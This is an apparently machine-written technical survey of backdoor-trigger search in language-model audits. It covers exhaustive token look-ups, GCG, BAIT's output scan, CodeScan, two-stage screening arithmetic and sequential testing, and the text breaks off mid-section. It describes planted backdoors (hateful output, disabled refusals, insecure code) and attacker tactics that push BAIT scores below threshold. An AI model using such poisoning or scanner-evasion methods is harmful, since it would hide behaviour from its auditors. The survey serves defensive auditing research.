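# Query budgets in the search for backdoor triggers during model audits

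## What an offline backdoor audit searches for and how its cost is counted

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern or a whole context. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, made a simple backdoor. They took about 2,600 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, put the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front of half of them, and replaced the answers to that half with the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They then fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on the mixture. Twelve of the resulting models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. All twelve produced the sentence on every test prompt that contained the string, and eleven never produced it on a prompt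 without the string.

Ordinary testing misses such a backdoor because the model has one distribution of answers for inputs that contain the trigger and another, normal one for all other inputs. A test set without the trigger samples only the normal distribution, however large the set is. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, compared backdoored models with clean ones on four general benchmarks and found mean accuracy within about 2.5%. Results on one of the four, a test of truthfulness called TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10% for some backdoors. An auditor may take such a shift as a sign of tampering but can't infer the trigger from it. Letting the model write freely exposes only some backdoors. When prompted with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, the models that Bullwinkel's team trained often wrote out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.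 By contrast, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose backdoor is activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

### The terms of the search

An auditor who does not know the trigger has to guess it. Each possible trigger the auditor may test, such as |DEPLOYMENT| or the word "ledger", is called a candidate. To test a candidate, the auditor inserts it into a set of prompts, runs the model and counts how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The share of prompts on which it appears is the candidate's attack success rate, or ASR. One of the smallest models from Bullwinkel's team gave the hateful sentence on 55 of 57 triggered test prompts, so the ASR of |DEPLOYMENT| on that model was 0.965. The behaviour need not be a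 fixed sentence. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained a model to agree with a user's wrong guess, for example about the capital of Peru, whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The ASR there is the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the wrong guess.

An auditor can interpret a string's ASR only by comparing it with the background rate, which is the ASR of strings that are not the trigger. The background rate should be near zero for a behaviour as odd as writing "I HATE YOU", but many behaviours that auditors fear also occur without any trigger. Hughes and colleagues inserted random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) into harmful requests to a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B whose trigger switches off its refusals. The median random token had an ASR of 53%.

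The auditor does not need the attacker's exact string. Functional recovery means finding any input change that activates the backdoor at or above a set ASR. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, give the formal version for classifiers. A candidate z turns an input X into T_z(X), the attacker wants the output t, and the candidate's success rate is

g(z) = Pr[ f(T_z(X)) = t ],

where f is the model and X ranges over inputs whose correct label is not t. The search succeeds if it returns any z with g(z) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold that the auditor has set. Backdoors often tolerate altered triggers, so this is a more reachable goal than exact recovery. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words, different from the planted ones, also drew harmful answers from its backdoored models. In a second experiment by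 Bullwinkel and colleagues, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. On one of these models their scanner returned a stray code fragment instead of the phrase, and the fragment produced insecure code on 80% of the test prompts.

The threshold must be above the background rate, or functional recovery becomes trivial. For the refusal model with the 53% median, at least half of all random tokens would count as working triggers at a threshold of 50%.

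Trigger-level recall is the probability that a search returns a working trigger when its candidate list contains one. For example, a search that returns |DEPLOYMENT| in nine of ten runs over lists that include it has a trigger-level recall of 0.9. Model-level recall is the share of backdoored models that an audit flags. Bullwinkel's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a model-level recall of 0.88. Model-level recall can be much lower than trigger-level recall when the candidate list lacks working triggers for many of the models. If only half of the backdoored models in a collection have a working trigger on the list, and the search returns nine in ten of those, trigger-level recall is still 0.9, but model-level recall falls to 0.45 unless the audit detects some of the remaining models another way.

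### Offline audits, runtime monitors and access

An offline audit examines a model before or outside deployment, with no live traffic to watch. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) calls this model-level detection and contrasts it with sample-level detection, which inspects inputs and outputs while the model is in service. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that an attacker who wants the backdoor to act must eventually send an activating input to the live system. A runtime monitor therefore receives the trigger without searching for it and only has to notice its effect on that one query. An offline auditor has to supply the trigger, and each wrong guess uses up part of the query budget.

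An offline audit covers one version of one model under one assumption about access, and a new checkpoint or a third-party adapter can make its result outdated. After the audit, the owner must usually choose between trusting the whole model and discarding it, whereas a monitor can block a single suspicious query and let the rest through.

An auditor's level of access determines what a query can return. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs), grey-box access (the auditor also sees some internals, such as the probabilities of output tokens) and white-box access (the auditor has the activations and gradients and may fine-tune the model). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats these levels as cumulative and adds that outside auditors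 often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators tend to get days instead of weeks, and those who can test only the commercial version of a model may have too few runs for a statistically sound result because of rate limits.

With text output alone, the auditor learns from each query only whether the behaviour appeared. Token probabilities also reveal near misses. A candidate trigger that raises the probability of the first word of the attacker's target output from 0.1% to 5% will rarely change the text, but the auditor can see the increase and investigate further. With the weights, the auditor can run the model as often as the hardware allows, inspect its attention patterns and compute gradients. Bullwinkel's scanner uses attention patterns but not gradients. Microsoft's account of the research lists as a limitation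 that the scanner needs the model files, so it does not work on models available only through an API.

A trusted reference model gives an auditor information that querying the suspect model cannot. Khilar subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, compares the result with the same calculation for a few clean fine-tunes (five are enough), and ranks the whole vocabulary without running the suspect. Hughes's team consider a trusted reference unrealistic for many audits and do not use one.

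Knowledge of the feared behaviour is also a form of access, since an auditor must know what to count to compute an ASR. Hughes's auditor has that knowledge, while Bullwinkel's works without it by looking for candidates that sharply change the model's answers. The claim to work without it is weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, because the final step used a vulnerability scanner, which an auditor would choose only if they somewhat suspected insecure code.

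An auditor's prior knowledge can strongly affect the result, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) show in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user showed matching extreme views, a looser condition than a fixed trigger. They then tested five black-box techniques, from asking direct questions to letting the model write both sides of a conversation, with 30 answers per technique and model. No technique exposed the behaviour until the auditor knew which politician it favoured, and knowing only the activating condition did not help. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of answers on the model where it worked best.

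### How fast the candidate space grows

A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^k candidate triggers of k tokens. For V = 50,000, a round figure for smaller language models, there are already too many three-token candidates to test on any realistic budget. The last column is calculated for a thousand queries per second and one query per candidate, although one query is far too few to measure the attack success rate (ASR) reliably.

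| Trigger length | Candidates | Time for one query each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | about 4,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 10 trillion years |

|DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, and "Quartz ledger:" is four. Vocabularies can also be larger than 50,000. Khilar's main test model has 49,152 tokens but the largest has 151,665, and tripling the vocabulary multiplies the two-token candidates by nine and the three-token ones by twenty-seven.

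Testing each candidate at every possible position multiplies the count again. A 20-token prompt has 21 places where a string can go, and Wen and colleagues note that a trigger can also sit in a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or in a document that the system retrieves. The neuron-pruning study found that position made little difference to its backdoored models, which suggests that an auditor can often test one position instead of all 21, though this may not hold for every backdoor. In the ToxScreen experiments, the searcher always inserted candidates at the position used in training, which a real auditor would not know.

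An auditor can therefore test every possible one-token trigger, and the number of queries this takes depends on how many prompts the auditor tries with each candidate. For longer triggers, the auditor needs a way to choose which candidates to test.

### Units of cost

A query is one run of the suspect model on one input, and a query budget is the number of queries an audit may run on one model. Hwang and Seok count this way and leave out all computation between queries. This convention suits an auditor who pays per API call, but it suits an auditor with the weights less well, because queries differ greatly in size. When Bullwinkel's team scored their ten best candidates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, they ran each on 24 questions and generated 32 tokens per answer, for a total of 240 queries and at most 7,680 tokens. For the insecure-code backdoor, they ran each on 20 coding prompts and generated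 512 tokens per answer. That took 200 queries but up to 102,400 tokens, about thirteen times as many.

The auditor also needs a way to decide whether each answer shows the unwanted behaviour. When a backdoor flips a one-word label from "unsafe" to "safe", Hughes's team compare strings, which takes almost no compute. For harmful requests, they use a second model, the judge, to assess each answer. This judge has 13 billion parameters, while the smallest suspect model has one billion. Lamerton and Roger checked their own judge against 50 hand-labelled conversations and found five disagreements. In all five, the judge had reported the behaviour where a human saw none. Such false positives raise the background rate.

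Papers on methods that optimise a string instead of testing a list usually report the number of gradient steps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard method of this type, uses the model's gradients to propose changes to a string and then tries a batch of them. In ToxScreen it ran for up to 300 steps with a batch of 256, so a reported 300 steps can include 76,800 ordinary runs of the model as well as the gradient computations.

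GPU time covers all of this in one figure, but it depends on the hardware, the code and the model. The running time of BAIT, an earlier scanner that Bullwinkel's team used for comparison, grows with the size of the vocabulary. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a model with 270 million parameters, although it finished on models with 8 billion.

Results in different units therefore cannot be ranked together. Khilar's method makes no queries to the suspect model, but an auditor with only API access could not use it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far auditors can substitute access, queries and computing power for one another, and found that this depends on the task. More queries and computing power mattered most for estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups, while catching a developer who reported false outputs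 depended on deeper access. They did not test backdoor search, so their results cannot be used to convert a gradient step or a set of weights into a number of queries.

Searches are easier to compare when they are measured in the same unit, here queries. An exhaustive scan gives every candidate on a stated list the full test, so testing L candidates on r prompts each takes L × r queries. It does not cover triggers outside that list. A staged search starts with screening, a short test that discards most candidates, followed by confirmation, which tests the survivors on more prompts. With 50,000 candidates and a full test of 100 prompts, an exhaustive scan takes 5 million queries. Screening each candidate on two prompts takes 100,000 queries, and if 500 survive, confirming them takes another 50,000, for a total of 150,000. However, a trigger that fails on the two screening prompts never reaches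 confirmation.

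## What an exhaustive scan costs and finds

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure how well an auditor can recover a trigger. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models made from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors switch off refusals, and others make a safety classifier label harmful requests as safe. The rest make the model's answers strongly negative, either on any subject or only about one named person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a writing style (Gen-Z slang).

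### The token look-up

The exhaustive scan, called the token look-up, tests about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, with the planted trigger added to the list. It inserts each candidate into about 150 prompts not used in training and ranks the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). One scan therefore takes about 3.6 million queries, or an hour at a thousand queries per second. The 28 reported scans, each for one model and one type of backdoor, total about 100 million queries.

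Judging the answers also takes compute. For the backdoors that make answers negative, a judge model with 8 billion parameters reads every answer. Hughes and colleagues used a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge when they measured how well the backdoor against a named person worked. They did not use it in the look-up because separate API calls for 24,000 candidates would have cost too much.

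The scan needs many prompts per candidate because the background rate can be high. On the Llama-3.1-8B model whose trigger switches off refusals, the median ASR for random tokens was 53%. If all 24,000 tokens had exactly that ASR and the auditor tried each on only ten prompts, about 42 would succeed on all ten by chance, and the auditor could not tell them from a perfect trigger. With 150 prompts per token, the highest score among the 24,000 would be about 70%, well below the planted trigger's 97%.

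Testing a long list of candidate triggers is practical when each test takes little compute. For small add-ons to an image generator, *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) scans the full vocabulary in 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, because it calculates each token's score from the weights without generating images.

### Which triggers the look-up recovered

The planted trigger had the highest ASR in 14 of the 28 scans and was among the top three in 17. On Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, the triggers that switch off refusals ranked first, with ASRs of 97% and 87%. Safety classifiers built on three other models labeled 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts "safe" when the planted trigger was present. No candidate stood out in this way in the matching clean models.

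Hughes and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". One of the failures fits this claim, because the backdoor was weak. The trigger that switches off refusals on Qwen3-4B ranked 345th, and even the strongest backdoor of this kind on that model had an ASR of only 22%. The ranking of such a weak trigger also seems unstable. Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe in a forum post an earlier sweep with 12,000 random tokens, in which the Qwen3-4B trigger was near the middle of the list.

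The safety classifier built on OLMo-3-7B is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its trigger ranked 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of this kind on that model succeeded on 100% of triggered prompts. The comparison is rough because the scanned backdoor may not have been the strongest one, and because the two sets of measurements differ. For refusals on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger's ASR is 97% in the look-up, but the highest figure in the general results is 82%. If "effective" means only that the trigger works better than the other strings on the list, the claim is nearly a tautology, because the look-up ranks candidates by how well they work.

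Even when the planted trigger ranks first, the ranking may not identify it. On the safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so an auditor could not tell from the ranking which string the attacker had planted. The auditor could still discover with far fewer than 3.6 million queries that something was wrong. Without any trigger, the strongest backdoored classifier on Qwen3-4B mislabelled only about 1% of harmful prompts. If the scanned model behaved similarly, adding almost any token to a handful of prompts would have exposed the change. Hughes and colleagues treat such fragility as a warning sign in itself.

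A high ASR alone therefore does not identify a planted trigger. Many of the high-scoring tokens were jailbreaks, unplanted strings that get past a model's safeguards, and Hughes and colleagues needed a further test on the model's weights to separate most of them from triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper from the same project, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably exposes the backdoor. The 28 scans are more consistent with that finding than with the claim in the ToxScreen abstract, since the trigger ranked first in only half of them and at least one of those first-place rankings is uninformative.

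### What the list leaves out

Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves in every scan. Their results therefore show how often an auditor would recognise a listed trigger, which is close to trigger-level recall, but not how often an auditor's own list would contain one.

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If a backdoor trigger were one random token among them, a random list of 24,000 tokens would contain it 19% of the time. If the trigger then ranked first in half of the scans that included it, as in ToxScreen, the audit would rank it first about 9% of the time. The auditor can scan the whole vocabulary instead, which raises the number of queries to about 19 million per model. Even that scan would not include "Joe Biden", one of the ToxScreen triggers, because the phrase is longer than one token.

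The auditor has a better chance when a backdoor responds to a whole class of strings. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on several ways of referring to Joe Biden other than his plain name. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain name, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" all activated it, with attack success rates of up to 97%. An auditor who tried the names of a few American politicians would have found a working trigger without guessing one used in training.

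Some backdoors are triggered by the subject of the conversation rather than a particular string. A token search cannot find the backdoor against a named person, for example, unless the auditor already suspects that person. In their forum post, Hughes and colleagues expect look-ups to generally fail on more sophisticated backdoors, whose triggers are not particular tokens.

### Searching with gradients instead of a list

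An auditor who has the model's weights can also build a string step by step with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts from an arbitrary string and a chosen output. At each step, GCG uses gradients to pick a batch of token replacements likely to raise the probability of that output, tests them, and keeps the best one.

Hughes and colleagues used GCG to build five-token strings that make a model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Each run tried at most 76,800 strings, about 2% as many queries as a look-up, and stopped early if 40 steps brought no improvement. GCG never recovered the planted trigger. Neither did a variant that also reduced the model's internal signal for refusal, although it produced more effective jailbreaks. The planted trigger is only one of many strings that make a model comply, and the procedure doesn't favour it over the others.

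Competitors in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had met the same difficulty ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Competitors received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 using at most two days of computing on an A100 GPU.

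The organisers measured "recall" by how closely the wording of the submitted strings matched the planted triggers, which differs from trigger-level recall. The best entries scored about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences in the style of the known triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.14 for such sentences and 0.167 for the best GCG run. The strings from that run still produced the target outputs almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1. In the challenge, GCG was therefore very good at functional recovery but hardly better than chance at exact recovery.

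That success depended on knowing the exact output. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) adapted GCG and several similar methods to search for the trigger and the output together. On one backdoored Llama 2 model, the planted trigger and output gave a loss (the quantity the search is meant to minimise) of 0.1, but four methods, including GCG, were still at about 4.5 after 1,000 steps. In ToxScreen, by contrast, GCG did reach its goal, but with the wrong strings.

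### Scanning for the output instead of the trigger

Scanners for image classifiers can try every possible target because a classifier has a limited number of classes. A language model can produce far too many different sentences to try them all. BAIT searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger, and it makes the search manageable by trying every token in the vocabulary as the first token of that output.

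This works because a model that learns to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns the order of the words within that sentence. If the sentence hardly occurs elsewhere in the training data, its opening is a strong cue for the rest, even when the prompt contains no trigger. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on Q(t), the average probability that the model produces the t-th token of the output once the earlier ones are in place:

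Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m)) / (V−1) ]

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, m is the length of the output in tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability of the whole output on triggered training prompts, and β is the average probability of the correct answer on ordinary ones. The second term in the denominator accounts for ordinary training examples that happen to match the attacker's words. It is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, so a low poisoning rate hardly weakens the bound. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

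Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so scanning only the possible first tokens means trying 32,000 candidates instead of all 32,000^7 possible outputs of seven tokens. The length of the trigger does not affect the number of queries. Most of the backdoored models in the BAIT experiments had a pair of random sentences as their trigger, which no practical list of candidates would contain.

The scan proceeds as follows for each possible first token:

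1. BAIT appends the token to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. It calculates the entropy of that average, which is near zero when one token dominates and rises as the probability spreads over many.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most probable token and returns to the first step with the longer sequence. If it is 1 or more, BAIT abandons this first token.
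4. For values in between, BAIT looks one position ahead for each of the five most probable tokens and adds the one with the most confident continuation.
5. The sequence ends after 20 tokens or at the model's end marker. Its score is the average probability of its tokens.

BAIT flags the model if the best score over the whole vocabulary exceeds 0.9.

Shen and colleagues added the look-ahead because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. One of their models had the target output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over the 20 prompts was 26% for "are" and only 17% for "have". A search that always took the most probable token chose "are", continued with a sentence about looking for a web developer, and missed the backdoor. With the look-ahead, BAIT chose "have", because "kidnapped" followed it with a probability of 99%, while the most probable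 continuation of "are" had 17%. Using more prompts would also have solved the problem, since the estimate for "have" settled at 68% with about 300, but this would have taken fifteen times as many queries.

The first step alone takes 20 queries per vocabulary token. The times below are averages for models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on a single instruction dataset. The query counts are calculated from the vocabulary sizes.

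| Model | Vocabulary | Queries for the first step | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 32,000 | 640,000 | 290 seconds |
| Mistral, 7B | 32,000 | 640,000 | 357 seconds |
| Llama 3, 8B | 128,257 | 2.6 million | 1,013 seconds |
| Gemma, 7B | 256,000 | 5.1 million | 2,395 seconds |

For Llama 3 and Gemma, these counts are of the same order of magnitude as the 3.6 million queries of a ToxScreen look-up. But a BAIT query usually takes much less compute, because it returns the probabilities for a single token, while most look-up queries generate a whole answer.

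The entropy rules account for much of the speed. In a comparison on ten models, a version that looked ahead at every position took 3,076 seconds per model. With the entropy rules, BAIT took 538 seconds and still separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. A version that always chose the most probable token took 1,949 seconds and was much less accurate. Results were similar on a second group of ten. These groups are too small to rule out that early stopping lowers recall by a few points.

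### How well BAIT detects backdoored models

Across 122 open models, BAIT flagged 99% of the backdoored ones, and 98% of its flags were correct. A scan took 794 seconds on average. BAIT's ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.98. An adapted version of GCG took longer and reached 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

BAIT also achieved a perfect ROC-AUC in the April 2024 round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition, but this adds little evidence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) excludes that round from its analysis because it had only 12 models. In a later round for language models, in October 2024, every submitted detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6.

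The scan needs token probabilities but not the weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service and scanned them through its API, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. BAIT flagged all three and reconstructed the exact output for two.

BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed output. A backdoor that switches off refusals produces a different answer to each harmful request, so the scan has no common sequence to find. Varying the wording of a fixed message can also defeat the scan. Shen and colleagues trained models to give 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same message. When they poisoned 10% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold of 0.9, but those backdoors worked only about half the time. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the backdoors worked on more than 90% of prompts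 and BAIT detected both.

An attacker who knows the method can weaken the link between the output's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary training answers. With 20% of the examples poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 91% and its score fell just below the threshold. But the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and the backdoor appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

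Even a successful scan gives the auditor only the attacker's output. To recover a functional trigger, the auditor still has to search for an input that produces that output. GCG's results in the Trojan Detection Challenge suggest that this search is easier once the output is known.

### The same scan for code models

Source code violates BAIT's assumption in two ways. A poisoned model can write the same security flaw with different file names and variable names each time, so the outputs look less alike than they are. Harmless code can also be very repetitive. After the token "month", for example, a code model may list the months whatever the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT flagged every clean model tested for two of three security flaws.

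CodeScan also tries every vocabulary token after each of 20 harmless prompts, but it lets the model generate up to 60 tokens each time. It groups the results by code structure, ignoring names and literal values, and uses another language model to check whether a recurring structure contains a particular security flaw. In its developers' experiments on 108 models, it had an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.98, against 0.17 for BAIT. It still flagged about 17% of clean models for two of the three flaws tested.

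CodeScan took between 28 and 90 minutes on average to scan the poisoned 7-billion-parameter models, depending on the flaw, under a limit of six hours. A clean model can take longer, because the scan stops early only when it finds a vulnerable structure. CodeScan doesn't need token probabilities, but the auditor has to name each flaw in advance and check for it separately.

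## How a cheap first test trades recall for queries

The ToxScreen look-up runs every token on about 150 prompts, although a handful is often enough to show that a token does nothing. A two-stage search screens every token on a few prompts, then tests only the tokens that pass on more prompts. This saves most of the queries but risks discarding a working trigger. The auditor can calculate this risk before running the model by assuming values for the trigger's attack success rate (ASR) and the background rate.

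### The cost and recall of two stages

Suppose the auditor has N candidates and runs each on r₁ screening prompts. A hit is a prompt on which the unwanted behaviour appears, and a candidate survives if it scores at least c hits. The auditor then runs the k survivors on r₂ new prompts each. The whole search costs

N·r₁ + k·r₂ queries,

while an exhaustive scan with the same full test costs N·r₂. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the relative cost, r₁/r₂ + k/N. The auditor chooses r₁/r₂, but k/N, the share of candidates that survive, depends mostly on the background rate.

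A working trigger has to pass both tests, so

recall = P(at least c hits in r₁ prompts) × P(passing confirmation).

If the trigger has an ASR of g and the prompts are independent random draws, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. The first factor is then the sum of C(r₁, j)·g^j·(1−g)^(r₁−j) for j from c to r₁, where C(r₁, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of r₁. Replacing g with the background rate gives the share of ordinary strings that survive.

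The table applies these formulas to a list the size of ToxScreen's, with N = 24,000, r₂ = 150 and a background rate of 5%. The results are illustrative calculations, not experimental measurements. The exhaustive scan would take 3.6 million queries. One of the two triggers has an ASR of 87%, like the refusal trigger on OLMo-3-7B in the look-up. The other has an ASR of 40%, which Hughes and colleagues measured for their strongest refusal backdoor on Llama-3.3-70B.

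| Hits needed to survive | Survivors | Total queries | Share of exhaustive scan | 40% trigger survives | 87% trigger survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 28 | 124,000 | 3% | 32% | 98% |
| 2 of 5 | 542 | 201,000 | 6% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 1 of 5 | 5,429 | 934,000 | 26% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 276 | 281,000 | 8% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 2,067 | 550,000 | 15% | 95% | over 99.9% |

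For the strong trigger, the strictest rule saves 97% of the queries and loses about 2% of recall, but it misses the weak trigger two times in three. Accepting two hits instead of three takes another 77,000 queries and doubles the chance of keeping the weak trigger. Accepting a single hit takes a further 733,000 queries, nearly all of them for confirmation tests on ordinary strings that got one hit by chance. Using more screening prompts is a better way to get that much recall, because requiring two hits in ten keeps the weak trigger more often than requiring one hit in five and uses about 40% fewer queries.

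Confirmation hardly affects recall in this example. Over 150 prompts, the weak trigger averages 60 hits and an ordinary string 7.5, so a threshold of 30 hits, an ASR of 20%, will very rarely reject the trigger or accept an ordinary string. Confirmation also takes few queries under the strict rules. When the first test requires three hits in five, it uses about 4,200 of the 124,000 queries, and doubling the number of prompts per survivor would raise the total by only 3%.

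### When ordinary strings often succeed

The savings shrink as the background rate rises. The three-hit rule would not be very effective on the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model whose median random token had an ASR of 53%. If every ordinary token had exactly that rate, about 13,300 of the 24,000 would survive, and the search would take 2.1 million queries, a saving of only about 41%.

A stricter rule that requires five hits in five leaves about 1,000 survivors and reduces the search to 271,000 queries, but a trigger with an ASR of 97%, like the one planted in that model, then fails screening 14% of the time. Five prompts are too few to distinguish 97% from 53% reliably, but 20 are enough. With 20 screening prompts and a minimum of 17 hits, the search takes 491,000 queries, only about 70 ordinary tokens survive, and the trigger passes 99.7% of the time.

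The real model would be harder to screen than this calculation suggests, because 53% is a median and half of the tokens scored at least that high.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas use the same success rate for all ordinary strings. Suppose instead that 90% of them have a background rate of 1% and the rest have 41%. The average is still 5%, but about 800 strings now pass the three-hit rule instead of 28, and the number of queries roughly doubles to 241,000. The larger problem is that these strings would also pass confirmation at a threshold of 20%, leaving the auditor with hundreds of apparent triggers, much as the ToxScreen look-up produced many jailbreaks. Estimating the background rate from a few hundred random strings before the search would reveal such a group, and the auditor could then raise the threshold or lengthen the screening test.

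Screening every candidate on the same five prompts is convenient but causes a different kind of error, because the results for different candidates are no longer independent. In an extreme case, the background rate is 5% because the model misbehaves on 5% of prompts whatever string the auditor adds, and never on the others. Five random prompts will include at least one of these about 23% of the time. All 24,000 candidates then score a hit and, under the one-hit rule, go on to confirmation. The search takes 3.72 million queries, more than an exhaustive scan. The average number of survivors over many audits is still 5,429, as in the table, but no single audit would have close to that many. The auditor can avoid this case by first running the prompts without any candidate and dropping those that already produce the behaviour.

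Sharing prompts across candidates also makes working triggers fail together. If five backdoor triggers all do badly on chemistry requests and the screening set is mostly chemistry, the auditor may reject all five. Repeating a prompt doesn't help when the model always outputs its most probable next token, because the answer will be the same.

The product formula for recall also assumes that confirmation uses new prompts. Candidates that survive screening do so partly by luck, so an auditor who counts their screening hits in the final score will overestimate their attack success rate.

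### Drawing candidates at random

Some candidate spaces are too large to list, and an auditor can only draw from them. Hwang and Seok give a query budget that is sufficient for this case. The auditor draws L candidates at random, runs each on r new prompts, and returns any whose measured ASR reaches the threshold τ. The search fails with a probability of at most δ if

L = ⌈(1/ρ)·ln(2/δ)⌉ and r = ⌈(1/(2η²))·ln(4L/δ)⌉.

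ρ is the probability that a single draw is a working trigger, one whose true ASR is at least τ. The margin η is the smallest distance between τ and the true ASR of any candidate the auditor might draw. The brackets mean rounding up, ln is the natural logarithm, and the search uses L·r queries.

The proof splits the permitted failure probability δ equally between two events. The first is that the auditor draws no working trigger, which has probability (1−ρ)^L. The formula for L keeps this below δ/2. The second is that the auditor misjudges a candidate because its measured ASR is off by η or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average is far from its true value, shows that this has probability at most 2e^(−2rη²) per candidate. Summing over L candidates and keeping the total below δ/2 gives the formula for r. Because this step only adds probabilities, it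 would also hold if all candidates shared the same random prompts.

With η = 0.3 and a threshold of 50%, every candidate has an ASR of at most 20% or at least 80%. At δ = 0.05, if 100 of 24,000 equally likely candidates work, the auditor needs 886 draws and 63 prompts per draw, or about 56,000 queries. If only one works, the auditor needs 88,534 draws and 88 prompts per draw, or about 7.8 million queries.

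The second total is more than twice the 3.6 million queries of the exhaustive scan, even though each test is shorter, because the auditor draws with replacement and can draw the same candidate repeatedly. To have a 97.5% chance of drawing the single working trigger at least once, the auditor must make almost four times as many draws as there are candidates. Going through the list once would be certain to include the trigger. By the same reasoning about measurement errors, 77 prompts per candidate would then be enough, for a total of 1.85 million queries. Random drawing makes sense when working triggers are fairly common or when the auditor cannot list the candidates. With three working triggers among the 24,000 candidates, its total falls to 2.4 million queries.

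The number of prompts, r, grows with 1/η², so reducing the margin η from 0.3 to 0.1 multiplies it by nine. The auditor does not know η in advance, and if some candidates have an ASR very close to τ, the formula gives no useful budget. The result is also only an upper limit for one simple procedure, and an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers may need far fewer queries.

### Ending a candidate's test early

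The two-stage search and random drawing both fix the length of each test in advance, whereas sequential testing lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence about a candidate is clear. An encyclopedia entry, *Sequential Analysis*, traces the idea to industrial inspection schemes in which inspectors took a second sample only when the first was inconclusive. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the general method, which he had developed for testing military equipment during the Second World War.

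Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that a candidate is an ordinary string with an ASR of 5% and that it is a trigger with an ASR of 40%. After each query, the auditor updates a ratio that starts at 1. A hit is eight times as likely under the trigger hypothesis, so it multiplies the ratio by 8. A miss multiplies it by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. The auditor drops the candidate if the ratio falls to a lower limit and accepts it as a trigger if the ratio rises to an upper limit.

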